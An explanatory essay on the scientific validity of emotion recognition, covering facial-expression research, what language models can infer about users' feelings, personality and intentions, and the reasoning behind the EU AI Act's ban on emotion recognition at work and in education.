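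In their reply, *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They point out that the association is up to 50% larger than the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology. They also think it would have been larger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had not excluded some relevant studies, including those that followed the same person across different moments.

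Both sides can be right because they apply different standards. A correlation of .30 is good evidence that emotions and expressions are connected, which is what matters to a theorist. But variation in one accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other, which is little help to a manager judging one employee. The excluded studies matter more for that purpose because, like them, an employer who monitors the same worker for months is comparing one person across different moments.

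*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) examined 604 published photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker leaving a bar as a Porsche backs into his Harley. Volunteers rated which of 13 emotions each scenario would evoke, and three FACS experts coded the faces. The researchers scored how many movements each face shared with the expression predicted for the emotion, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The typical score was 0.50 for happiness, 0.44 for both fear and surprise, and below 0.4 for anger, disgust and sadness.

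The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios, and about half of their scowls came in scenarios about something else. Anger was the leading emotion in 128 of the 604 scenarios (21%), so in an office where anger was less common, a smaller share of scowls would accompany anger. More intense scenarios did not produce clearer faces. Averaged over the nine emotions the researchers could test this way, 58% of the faces that matched a predicted expression came from scenarios about other emotions. For the most intense scenarios the figure was 77%, possibly because these evoked several emotions at once. The study used still photographs, which leave out movement. The actors were also performing emotions they may not have felt, so the study is better evidence about how people convey emotion than about how they look when they feel it.

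Other researchers have found more consistent patterns. In 2021 Alan Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to look for 16 kinds of facial expression in six million videos from 144 countries, and found that each kind tended to occur in similar situations across the world. But their software had learned to recognise the expressions from human ratings. They also compared expressions with situations, not with feelings, and people around the world may smile at weddings even if not all of them are happy.

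*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) is more relevant to feelings. The researchers showed 2,185 emotionally evocative videos to viewers, most of them in North America, Europe and Japan, recorded 45,231 facial reactions, and asked the viewers what they had felt. The viewers' reports varied along 21 dimensions of emotion, and their facial expressions predicted at least 12 of these. Many facial movements went with similar experiences in Japan and the West, though they differed in intensity. This is good evidence that faces carry information about more than six feelings. But the researchers also found "massive individual differences", so a pattern that is clear across all the reactions can still be a poor guide to what a person felt during any one of them.

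### Two theories of emotion

Researchers explain these results with two competing theories. Basic emotion theorists hold that anger, fear and some other emotions are evolved states, each with a characteristic pattern of expression, bodily change and behaviour. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, write that on this view emotions are genetically hardwired and genuinely displayed on the face, so recognising them does not depend on who is looking.

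The theory treats the scowl as a prototype, so it allows for angry people who don't scowl. They may be hiding their feelings or following local rules about what to show, or the expression itself may vary by region. The theory's defenders can reasonably add that a film clip in a laboratory provokes only mild anger, and that volunteers may be too polite to show it, so the link between anger and scowling may be stronger outside the laboratory. They can also argue that a common mechanism would explain why the predicted expressions appear more often than chance and why people in different cultures interpret posed faces so similarly. Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner, who wrote the article published alongside the review, think that there are more than 20 such emotions and that people express them with the voice and body as well as the face.

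Barrett is a leading proponent of the rival theory of constructed emotion. On her account, "anger" is a name for many different events, which the brain assembles from past experience and present circumstances. An angry person may scowl to get past one obstacle and smile to get past another, and neither face is the one true expression of anger. This theory explains well why researchers have repeatedly failed to find a pattern of bodily changes unique to any emotion. Pooled results from hundreds of experiments show that skin conductance, a measure of sweating, can rise, fall or stay the same in anger. Brain-imaging researchers have found patterns for particular emotions, but the patterns differ from study to study.

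Le Mau and colleagues also provide some support. They used a computer to group the actors' scenarios by their emotional ratings, choosing the grouping that made the faces within each group most alike. Of the 34 groups with at least moderately consistent faces, only one resembled the predicted expression of a single emotion, fear. Basic emotion theorists can answer that the instruments are still crude, and Barrett and colleagues concede that current biological measures may not be sensitive enough.

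The theories differ on whether there is a fixed inner category for a machine to detect. Suppose a claims handler learns that a colleague has taken credit for her work, and keeps a pleasant expression all afternoon. Under basic emotion theory, she is in the same kind of state as a man shouting at another driver, but is suppressing its expression. A good enough detector might find that state in both. Under constructed emotion theory, her anger is as real as his, but the two states need not share any physical feature. A machine would have nothing fixed to look for, though it might still learn how this particular woman behaves on days when she would call herself angry.

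Neither theory supports software that infers anger from every scowl. Keltner, a prominent basic emotion theorist, has written with Daniel Cordaro that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between sets of facial movements and emotional experiences. The dispute matters more for how long a ban should last. If basic emotion theory is correct, today's failures may be measurement problems that engineers will eventually solve. If emotions are constructed, a detector that works on everyone may never exist, but one that works on a single person after long observation might still be possible.

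### The ground-truth problem

A company that wants to build an anger detector needs thousands of pictures of faces, each correctly labelled as angry or not. It can ask people to pose expressions, or collect existing pictures and have somebody label them. An article in the Brazilian outlet Meio & Mensagem describes a company where one person does the labelling, and calls this an extremely common approach.

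A system trained on such labels learns to predict what the labeller would say, and its advertised accuracy is the share of new faces for which its prediction matches the labeller's answer. Barrett and colleagues advise readers of emotion research to replace the word "accuracy" with "agreement" or "consensus".

Labellers can all agree on what emotion a face shows and still be wrong about what the person feels. Barrett's 2022 article uses a close-up of Serena Williams celebrating after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Her eyes are pinched shut and her mouth is wide open, and she appears to be screaming in terror. If every labeller wrote "fear", a system that also answered "fear" would be scored as correct despite being wrong about Williams. Hiring more labellers would not reveal the mistake, because they would be looking at the same close-up.

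The company could instead ask people what they feel. Self-report is the measure of emotion that researchers most often compare with facial movements, and it would have settled the Williams case. But people can have an emotion without noticing it, and some have great difficulty putting feelings into words. People may also have good reasons to lie at work. If the system labels a worker angry and the worker denies it, the disagreement alone does not show whether the system made a mistake or the worker gave a false answer.

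Using a bodily measure, such as heart rate or brain activity, raises the same difficulty. To learn which pattern indicates anger, researchers must first know when their volunteers are angry. They can ask the volunteers, which brings back the problems of self-report, or decide for themselves what ought to make people angry.

Researchers can go wrong when they decide which emotion a face shows, as they did in a 1983 experiment with babies. They gave each baby a biscuit, put it out of reach, and interpreted the babies' scowls as anger. The only evidence that the babies were angry rather than confused or upset was the scowl itself and the researchers' own intuition about losing a biscuit. Members of the team later concluded that the facial movements went with distress in general.

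Emotions can still be measured. When a person's own report, her behaviour and the events of her day all indicate the same emotion, researchers can be fairly confident about what she feels. But a detector needs thousands of such cases, gathered in settings like the one where the customer will use it, and collecting them costs much more than labelling pictures.

A vendor might try to avoid the problem by predicting something anyone can check, such as which workers will resign. The predictions might be accurate, and that might be all an employer wants, but their accuracy would not be evidence that the workers with high scores were angry.

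### What more context could mend

Some of these failures come from using too little information. A system that analyses only a worker's face cannot tell anger from concentration, but one that also uses data showing she is checking a spreadsheet could discount her scowl as a sign of anger. Video would help where still photographs mislead. *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* (Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori, 2023) describes each emotional display as a complex event that involves muscles throughout the body, and a single frame of a face captures very little of that. Records of one person over time could show what a scowl usually means for her, and data from more cultures could correct for local differences in how people express emotion.

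Simpler technical faults may also disappear. Under ideal laboratory conditions, software matches expert coders more than 90% of the time in identifying which facial muscles have moved. In a 2017 competition that used everyday images, the figure was below 83%. Better cameras and more varied training data should narrow that gap.

Barrett and colleagues recommend research that combines facial movements with measures such as posture, gait, tone of voice, gaze, heart activity, portable brain imaging, and Bluetooth data on where people are and who is with them. They think that only a large set of measures like this is likely to identify emotions reliably and specifically. Such monitoring may be acceptable for volunteers in a study. But an employer could answer the charge of invalidity only by monitoring workers far more closely, which the harm-if-accurate argument condemns.

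Context cannot replace a missing signal. If the claims handler hides her anger completely, a system that knows about her afternoon can infer only what people in her position tend to feel. When people in a study by Le Mau and colleagues judged an actor's face together with its scenario, their ratings correlated more closely with ratings of the scenario alone (typically .84) than with ratings of the face alone (.66). A system with the same information might also rely more on the situation than on the face, like the software that labels every caller with a cancelled flight as frustrated. People also show emotions they don't feel. Preschool children in one experiment smiled and thanked an adult for a broken pair of sunglasses, and a call-centre agent has stronger reasons to smile. Context can reveal that someone has a motive to pretend, but not what that person feels.

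More context would not solve the problem with the ground truth either. If labellers saw the whole Williams photograph, they would probably stop writing "fear", so their labels would improve. But the labels would still be guesses about her feelings, and the system would still learn to reproduce them. To show that its detector identifies what workers feel, and not just what observers think they feel, a vendor would need honest reports from people doing the same jobs who could be sure that their employer would never see the answers.

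## What language models can infer about their users

People tell chatbots things a camera can't pick up, such as what has happened to them, how they feel about it and what they plan to do, sometimes over many months. The claims handler who kept a pleasant expression after a colleague took credit for her work might tell an AI assistant the same evening that she is furious. The experiments on faces are therefore weak evidence about how well an AI system can infer emotions from what people tell it. The European Commission reads the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work as covering only inferences from biometric data, so the ban would not cover an inference from her words.

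### How a user model forms

A chatbot's most direct source of information about a user is what the user says. If the handler types that she is furious, the chatbot has to infer almost nothing, although she may be exaggerating.

A model can also infer things from a user's writing style. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), a study of AI agents that make choices on people's behalf, researchers had a model write a psychological description of each participant from the participant's ChatGPT messages. They told it to consider what the person talked about and left out, as well as tone, humour and emotional expression.

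A language model processes the earlier messages in a conversation along with the latest one. Some products also keep information between conversations. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers in mental health are moving from programs that classify single posts to companions that keep a profile and a memory for each user.

Stored information about a user is not enough to establish what they are feeling now. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says, "I've been taking the new medication for two weeks". The user may be worried about side effects, pleased with their progress, or thinking of stopping. A stored record could supply the name of the drug and last month's complaints, but the system would still have to infer the user's current state of mind.

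A user's voice can help a language model infer things about them. Older voice assistants transcribed speech and passed only the text to the language model. Many newer ones process the sound itself, as He, Qi and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, so tone, pauses and laughter can affect the answer. Some models also accept images and video.

Unlike a camera, a chatbot can ask questions. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats asking questions as a separate method of psychological measurement, alongside analysing text that people have already written and combining language with voice, face or bodily signals. However, an employee may not answer honestly.

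### Written profiles and internal activity

Some user models are written down as profiles. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes instructions for a model to extract one from a conversation. It must list as many attributes of the user as possible, with a reason and a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each. Anything the user said explicitly scores at least 0.9, while a guess that is "very speculative but plausible" scores below 0.3 but is still included. A user who could see the profile could at least dispute its entries.

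However, there may be no single profile to see. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes assistants that select and transform retained information differently for each request. The handler's assistant might draw on her quarrel with her colleague when helping with a difficult email, and on her salary when recommending a restaurant.

Information about a user can also exist only in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers look for this information with a probe, which is a simple classifier. They run many conversations through the model, record the activations, and train the probe to predict something they already know about each user, such as age. If the probe also works on new conversations, the activations contain information about age. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces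 the method to decoding brain scans, though researchers can read every artificial neuron exactly.

Probes can mislead in the same way as brain decoders. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, then trained a classifier on only the words and word sequences in the same conversations, and it was 92% to 98% accurate. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so almost any method would have found them. Garg concludes that the scores do not establish whether the model represents its users internally.

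In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used real chats, along with prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. After each one, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as gender, education and trust in AI. They treated the model's answers, which they call its beliefs about the user, as the ground truth. They scored probes on a measure that penalises misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Probes trained on explicit cues about the user scored .98 or .99 on similar text but only .39 to .43 on the natural conversations. Probes trained on the natural conversations scored about .7.

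The team also tested whether the model used this information by compressing the activations into 128 numbers, altering those numbers to represent a different kind of user, and putting the result back into the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78% of the answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 13% for a random alteration of the same size. It also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes, so the alteration was not very precise.

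A probe of this kind shows what the model has inferred about the user, which may be false. If the model has wrongly classified the handler as hostile, even a perfect probe will indicate that she is hostile. Such a probe could help an auditor find out what a chatbot has inferred, but validating the inference requires comparing it with evidence from the person.

### Personality

Researchers usually compare a model's personality estimates with questionnaires that score people on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In 2024 Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate these traits from people's Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of .29 with people's self-reported scores.

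Newer models have not always done better. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on interviews in which US adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The best, GPT-4.1 Mini, reached a correlation of .25 with questionnaire scores for conscientiousness, and in the main test no model passed .15 for any other trait. A related model gave nearly the same scores each time the researchers repeated the test, but this consistency is not evidence of validity. The questionnaire had only ten questions, which limits how high the correlations could go, and GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even in 2025.

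Models seem to do better when they can ask questions. Li and colleagues report a correlation of up to .44 when GPT-4 conducted open-ended interviews. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash held 20 short conversations with each of 33 people, on subjects such as a recent mistake and how they had handled it. The correlations with questionnaire scores ran from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion. The participants, who were mostly young and educated, judged the model's profiles to be as accurate as the questionnaire's, but whether people find a profile plausible is a weaker test than whether it agrees with their questionnaire scores.

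Correlations are hard to picture, so the table converts each one into the chance that the model would rank two randomly chosen people in the right order. Guessing would give 50%. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation.

| Material | Correlation with self-report | Chance of ranking two people correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, average | .29 | 59% |
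| Interview transcripts, GPT-4.1 Mini, best trait | .25 | 58% |
| Interviews by GPT-4, best result | .44 | 65% |
| Guided chats, Gemini 2.5 Flash, worst trait | .38 | 62% |
| Guided chats, Gemini 2.5 Flash, best trait | .58 | 70% |

The studies used different participants, questionnaires and models, so the higher figures may come more from differences in method than from better AI. Matšenas and colleagues also cite a study in which ChatGPT-4's confidence in its personality estimates poorly matched their accuracy. This is a problem for written profiles that rely on confidence scores.

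### Emotion, depression and intention

Models have done better at estimating how people feel when they write. A 2026 research competition used US service-industry workers' written answers to the question "How are you feeling?". The workers also rated their own valence (how pleasant the feeling was) and arousal (how activated they felt), so the models' estimates could be compared with the writers' own ratings rather than observers' ratings.

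*UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which used GPT-5. Its estimates correlated with the workers' ratings at .667 for valence and .554 for arousal, compared with .557 and .299 for an older kind of language model. But about half of the training entries were lists of feeling words, and the rest were essays by people who had agreed to describe their feelings. A model that can interpret these entries may do worse with an email in which someone is trying to sound calm.

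Even people who willingly describe an experience leave things out. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) compared fans' ratings of an experience with the ratings a model predicted from their written comments. Two-thirds of the predictions were within one point of the fan's own rating, and just over a third matched exactly. On average, the predictions were about a point too low. One explanation is that people write about whatever was most vivid or frustrating, even when they enjoyed themselves overall.

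Results for voice are more mixed. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o was given clips of actors saying emotionally neutral sentences in a happy or angry voice. Among the clips it classified, it was right about 84.6% of the happy ones and 48.3% of the angry ones. Random guessing would be right half the time. If the same rates held in a workplace where 5% of clips were angry and the rest happy, only about one "angry" label in seven would be correct. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may well do better. However, the study measured how often GPT-4o identified the emotion each actor had to portray, which the actor may not have felt.

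Depression is more clearly defined than anger because clinicians have agreed criteria for it. Hu and colleagues describe models that search social media posts for signs of depression and others that help to score the PHQ-9, a standard symptom questionnaire. A model that predicts someone's PHQ-9 answers predicts only a screening result, and a clinician would need more information to make a diagnosis. Li and colleagues conclude that language models can assist with psychological assessment under controlled conditions but cannot yet replace validated tests or clinical judgement where the stakes are high.

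Intention is harder to check. Psychologists often use short stories about misunderstandings, white lies or sarcasm to test whether someone can infer other people's beliefs and intentions. GPT-4 did about as well as adults on one such test. But each story has a correct answer because its author decided what the characters were thinking, and there is no such answer key for a real user. Holmov and colleagues included whether the user was seeking the truth as one of their attributes, but their standard was the model's own opinion, not what the user intended. Later behaviour is only a partial check, since people change their minds.

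### Are language models "state-blind"?

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, January 2026) seems to contradict the good results on momentary emotion. It calls language models "state-blind" and gives the example of a student who asks for help in a panic one day and with confidence the next, and receives essentially the same answer both times.

They first tried to measure how much people vary. They took three Reddit posts by each of 1,667 users, all from different forums, and had GPT-4o fill in psychological questionnaires as if it were the author of each post. They modelled every score as the sum of a stable trait, a temporary state and measurement error, and then calculated the share of the variation that came from stable differences between people:

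stable share = Var(trait) / [Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error)]

This came to about 26%, and the paper attributes the other 74% to temporary states. But the calculation cannot separate states from errors, and the error appears substantial. The researchers extracted features from each post in two ways, and the two sets of scores for any single scale correlated at only .06 on average. They reply that the two methods agreed much better on the shape of a post's profile (.71) and that the 74% was stable across 26 different scales. Still, no Reddit user reported a feeling or filled in a questionnaire, so the 74% describes GPT-4o's interpretation of posts, not how much people's mental states vary.

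The claim that models are state-blind comes from a separate experiment, in which three models answered the same questions for users with six different psychological profiles. The answers hardly varied between profiles. This shows that the models did not adapt to the users, but they may still have been able to tell them apart. A chatbot might classify the student as panicking if asked, and otherwise reply as usual. Li and colleagues describe a similar distinction in research on how models reason about other minds: a model can predict what a person in a story will do without adapting to the person it is talking to. The state-blindness paper therefore criticizes how chatbots respond, but is weak evidence about what they can infer.

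### Forecasting the next emotion

A call centre might want to predict when a caller is about to lose patience. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) tested emotion forecasting on recorded conversations in which observers had rated the emotion in each turn. Using the speaker's previous rating as the forecast for the next turn scored .625, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best program that forecast directly from words and voice scored .140.

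The comparison was uneven because the simple rule used the observers' earlier ratings and the program did not. When the researchers gave a program those ratings too, it scored .629, barely better than the rule of repeating the previous rating. Nobody supplies ratings in a real call, and when the software had to estimate the caller's previous state itself, that rule scored .071.

The programs predicted whether an emotion was about to change somewhat better than guessing, scoring up to .305 on a measure where guessing would score about .237. On one of the four collections of conversations they did no better than chance, and for changes two or three turns ahead they predicted the direction correctly only 42% to 44% of the time. The programs were small enough to run on a laptop, so these results do not show what the largest models could do.

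Similarly, Hryhoryeva and colleagues got their best forecasts of changes in workers' feelings by using the workers' recent self-ratings and ignoring what they had written. The forecasts correlated with the actual changes at .675 for valence, compared with .615 for a simple calculation from the previous rating. A system can therefore predict a feeling fairly well from the pattern feelings tend to follow, without identifying any sign of the feeling itself.

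### Detecting distress and suicidal intent

OpenAI already tries to detect some mental states in ordinary chats. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes its work with more than 170 mental-health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress and guide people towards support. The company says this reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. In difficult test cases, clinicians found 52% fewer problematic answers from the newer model than from GPT-4o, according to the television station Denver7.

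These figures measure how good the answers were, and a chatbot can give a good answer without identifying the user's state. For example, it might do well on the test by responding kindly to everyone who mentions despair, even if it can't tell who is in danger. Conversely, Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports new research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring people to help. OpenAI warns that it built its tests from deliberately hard cases, so the error rates do not represent ordinary conversations. Nobody could use them to calculate how often an alert about a user would be right.

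OpenAI told NPR, for *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), that it trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect signs of risk. The company also uses what it calls safety summaries to help with risk that becomes clear only over time, because, it says, the signals can be "subtle, spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes produced content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

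In a given week, only about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI figures reported by Denver7. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented for illustration). Among a million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 and wrongly flag 9,985, so only 12% of its alerts would be correct. That may be acceptable if an alert leads ChatGPT to offer a helpline number, but much less acceptable if it goes to the person's employer.

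Even the 0.15% figure is based on how many people send messages with explicit signs of suicidal intent, which differs from how many intend to kill themselves. Some people in danger never mention it. A company can check its detector against clinicians' readings of a sample of chats, but the clinicians would be judging the same messages, just as the labellers of Serena Williams's face judged the same close-up.

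### Which problems with faces remain

Language models help most with the problem of missing context. The handler may tell a chatbot that she is checking a spreadsheet, that her colleague took credit for her work and that she slept badly, and the chatbot can ask about anything unclear. But it has only her side of the story, and she chooses which parts to tell. She may tell less to an assistant that her employer provides than to one she uses at home.

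Adding voice or facial expressions to text can also introduce new errors. Hu and colleagues warn that these signals remain ambiguous, and that systems that combine them with text may learn quirks of a dataset instead of emotions. In an experiment by He and colleagues, 43 synthetic voices said the same sentence, "I consider myself a great construction worker", so a model given only transcripts could not have told them apart. GPT-4o recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices and 35% of the female ones, although some variations of the test showed little or no bias.

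Individual differences are a smaller obstacle when a system has a long record of one person. The competition results give some support for this, since GPT-5's good score on arousal came largely from workers whose earlier entries and ratings were available as examples. For valence, examples from strangers worked nearly as well in the team's preliminary tests, perhaps because people use words like "miserable" similarly. Cultural differences are less well understood. The service workers and the people in Zhu and colleagues' interviews all lived in the United States, and Li and colleagues list too little testing across cultures among the main unresolved problems.

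A stronger model can compensate for the rarity of a mental state by raising fewer false alarms and by starting from a better estimate of how likely a particular person is to be in that state. For example, someone who has just described a humiliating meeting is more likely than usual to be angry. But if the model relies too heavily on that estimate, it will make the same mistake as software that labels every caller with a cancelled flight as frustrated.

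The ground-truth problem remains, but in a different form. Several of these studies used people's own reports, which are better evidence of a feeling than a stranger's judgement of a photograph. But Matšenas and colleagues concede that validating personality estimates against a questionnaire is circular, because nobody can observe personality directly. The difficulty is greatest where an inference would be most valuable. A manager does not need AI to learn that the handler is angry if she has said so. If she has said nothing, or denies it, the system's inference may be new to the manager, but her own account is either missing or contradicts it. Tests in which people willingly describe their feelings provide little evidence of how often a system is right in such cases.

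### Predicting what people do

An employer might decide that none of this matters so long as the system predicts behaviour, and language models show some promise at doing so. Matšenas and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and others, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they took the survey again two weeks later.

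But as with forecasts of who will resign, a correct prediction does not establish a mental state. If the handler turns down overtime as predicted, she may be burnt out, angry with her manager or looking after a sick parent, so the prediction is no evidence for a label such as "disengaged" in her appraisal.

### Populations and individuals

Researchers who build user profiles sometimes warn against applying them to individuals. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) infers personality-style profiles from real chats to compare methods across many users. It cautions against treating a profile as a reliable assessment of one user or basing consequential decisions on it.

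Peters and Matz's correlation of .29 shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model of that accuracy picks out the half of a company's million users who seem most anxious. About 59% of those selected, or 297,000 people, would really belong in the more anxious half, compared with 250,000 if the company had chosen at random. The 47,000 extra correct guesses could be very useful to an advertiser, or to somebody trying to manipulate people in large numbers. But there would still be a 41% chance that the model had put any one of the selected people in the wrong half.

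Combining more evidence about one person can narrow this gap, and the 70% figure from the guided chats shows some progress. But a manager cannot tell from an average improvement whether the system is right about the handler.

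## The European Union's ban and the reasons it gives

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. It has no exemption for accurate systems, so an employer cannot defend one by showing that it works. Yet the lawmakers' official explanation of the ban begins with doubts about the science. They added a second reason after Parliament had voted on its version, and also made the ban much narrower than Parliament wanted.

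### From no ban to a narrow one

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, did not include the ban in its 2021 proposal, as Wolters Kluwer points out. The draft sorted uses of AI into four risk categories, according to the campaigners Marda and Jakubowska, and its only requirement for most emotion recognition was to notify the people affected. Systems that public authorities used to detect emotions were "high-risk", which meant stricter rules but no ban. Alexandra Geese, a member of the European Parliament, said, "This sounds dystopian to me," GRC World Forums reported.

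That June, two official bodies asked for much more. The European Data Protection Board brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. Their joint opinion (EDPB and EDPS, 2021) called using AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and proposed banning it except for health and research. They gave no reason in that paragraph, but nearby they used both kinds of reason to support other bans. They objected to AI "whose scientific validity is not proven", with the polygraph as an example, and to crime prediction, because being "determined or classified by a computer" as to one's future behaviour affects human dignity.

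Campaigners wanted a broad ban too. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, asked the EU in its *Submission to European Commission adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) to outlaw AI that infers emotions, beliefs, preferences, intentions "or otherwise inner thoughts". In November 2021, 123 organisations signed a joint statement on the Act, but the first draft from Parliament's lead committees still had no ban on emotion recognition, which Access Now's *EU Parliament’s Draft Of AI Act* called troubling. In May 2022, Access Now and its allies published their own wording for a comprehensive ban, according to the group's *The EU AI Act proposal*. A later appeal to members of Parliament, published by ARTICLE 19 (2023), covered "emotions and mental states" inferred from physical, physiological, behavioural or biometric data.

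Parliament adopted its version in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. That version would have banned emotion recognition in policing, border control, work and education, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the vote. The summary describes the new bans collectively as covering "intrusive and discriminatory" uses of AI. But the reasons the European Parliament (2023) gave for banning emotion recognition were almost entirely about invalidity. Its text lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, and states that reliability problems, "and consequently, major risks for abuse", may arise especially in the four settings. The text does not mention privacy or unequal power.

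Parliament then had to agree a final text with the Council, which represents national governments. Henning, in *The Member States’ Wish List*, published a leaked Council proposal that limited the ban to work and education and made exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The final article is almost identical. After the two sides reached a deal in December 2023, EDRi complained in *EU AI Act* (2023) that the ban "illogically omits the most harmful uses of all", meaning policing, border control and migration.

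### Recital 44, sentence by sentence

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which lawmakers give their reasons. Kolman (2025), in *The regulation of emotion recognition systems in the EU*, notes that recitals are not binding in themselves but show what lawmakers intended and so help to interpret the articles. The official text on the European Commission's *Recital 44* page has six sentences, which run roughly as follows:

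1. There are "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of AI that infers emotions, particularly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the same person may do so differently at different times.
2. The main shortcomings include limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability.
3. Therefore, inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data may lead to discrimination and can intrude on people's rights and freedoms.
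4. Given the imbalance of power at work and in education, "combined with the intrusive nature of these systems", they could lead to unfavourable treatment of individuals or whole groups.
5. Therefore, the law should ban AI that detects people's emotional state in those settings.
6. The ban should not cover systems strictly for medical or safety reasons.

The first two sentences of Recital 44 state the invalidity argument and closely follow Parliament's text. The criteria in both come from the 2019 review of research on faces, but the recital applies them to every kind of biometric data.

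The third sentence moves from one argument to the other with a "therefore" that is only partly justified. Poor generalisability could well cause discrimination, for instance if software trained mostly on one culture misinterprets people from another. But unreliability does not make a system intrusive. A system that films a worker's face all day is intrusive whether or not its labels are correct, and correct labels would reveal more about her.

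The fourth sentence, which replaced Parliament's warning about reliability, would still apply if the science improved, because an employer with an accurate stress score would have at least as much power over the claims handler as one with an inaccurate score. "Unfavourable treatment" could result from either, so the sentence is a reason to protect both the handler who was wrongly labelled as stressed and her colleague who really was stressed. But it does not explain why weaker rules, such as a ban on using the scores in promotion decisions, would be inadequate.

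When the Commission later summarised Recital 44, it gave the second argument more weight. It named the rights at stake as privacy, human dignity and freedom of thought, none of which the recital mentions. It also wrote that lawmakers limited the ban to work and education to address the imbalance of power there. To support the doubts about accuracy, it cited the ACLU's article on the 2019 review, which had claimed more than the review did.

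### How the Commission reads the ban

The summary appears in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively. The Commission reads the ban as applying when four conditions are met: somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system; the system infers emotions; it does so at work or in education; and the purpose is neither medical nor safety-related.

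Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but the Commission reads the ban as limited to inferences from such data "for consistency reasons", because the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system has that limit. It interprets biometric data broadly, to include typing rhythm, gait, heartbeat and brain activity as well as faces and voices. The ban therefore stops an employer from inferring anger from how a worker types, but not from what the worker writes.

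The article does not mention intentions either, but the Commission again interprets the ban as covering them, and the Dutch data-protection authority agrees. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* considers the point unsettled and gives the example of software that detects from an employee's face in video calls that they intend to resign. The third sentence of Recital 44 mentions intentions, but the fifth, which calls for the ban, refers only to "the emotional state of individuals".

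The Commission distinguishes observing an expression from interpreting it. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its newsreaders smile, but software that infers they are happy is recognising emotion. Calling the emotion an "attitude" does not change this. Physical states such as pain and fatigue fall outside the definition of emotion, so a haulage company may use AI to warn drivers who are getting tired. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this line is hard to draw, because people can mistake signs of pain or fatigue for emotion.

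The Commission also defines the settings broadly. "Workplace" covers job applicants, trainees, volunteers and the self-employed, wherever they work. "Education" covers admissions as well as teaching at every level. A university may use eye-tracking software to catch cheating in an online exam, but not to detect anxiety. Someone learning a language at home may use an app that recognises emotions, but a school may not require its students to use the same app.

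The two exceptions are narrow. The Commission limits therapeutic uses to medical devices with a CE mark, which indicates that they meet EU product rules. General stress monitoring does not qualify, nor does software to detect burnout or depression among staff, so the insurance company could not exempt its wristbands by calling them a well-being programme. But an employer may use emotion recognition to assist autistic employees or to make work more accessible to people who are blind or deaf.

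The safety exception covers threats to life and health but not theft or fraud. An employer might lawfully monitor stress or concentration in workers who operate dangerous machines or handle dangerous chemicals. Even then, the employer must have an explicit need, check whether a less intrusive method would work, and limit the monitoring to what is strictly necessary. Nobody may reuse the data to judge a worker's performance.

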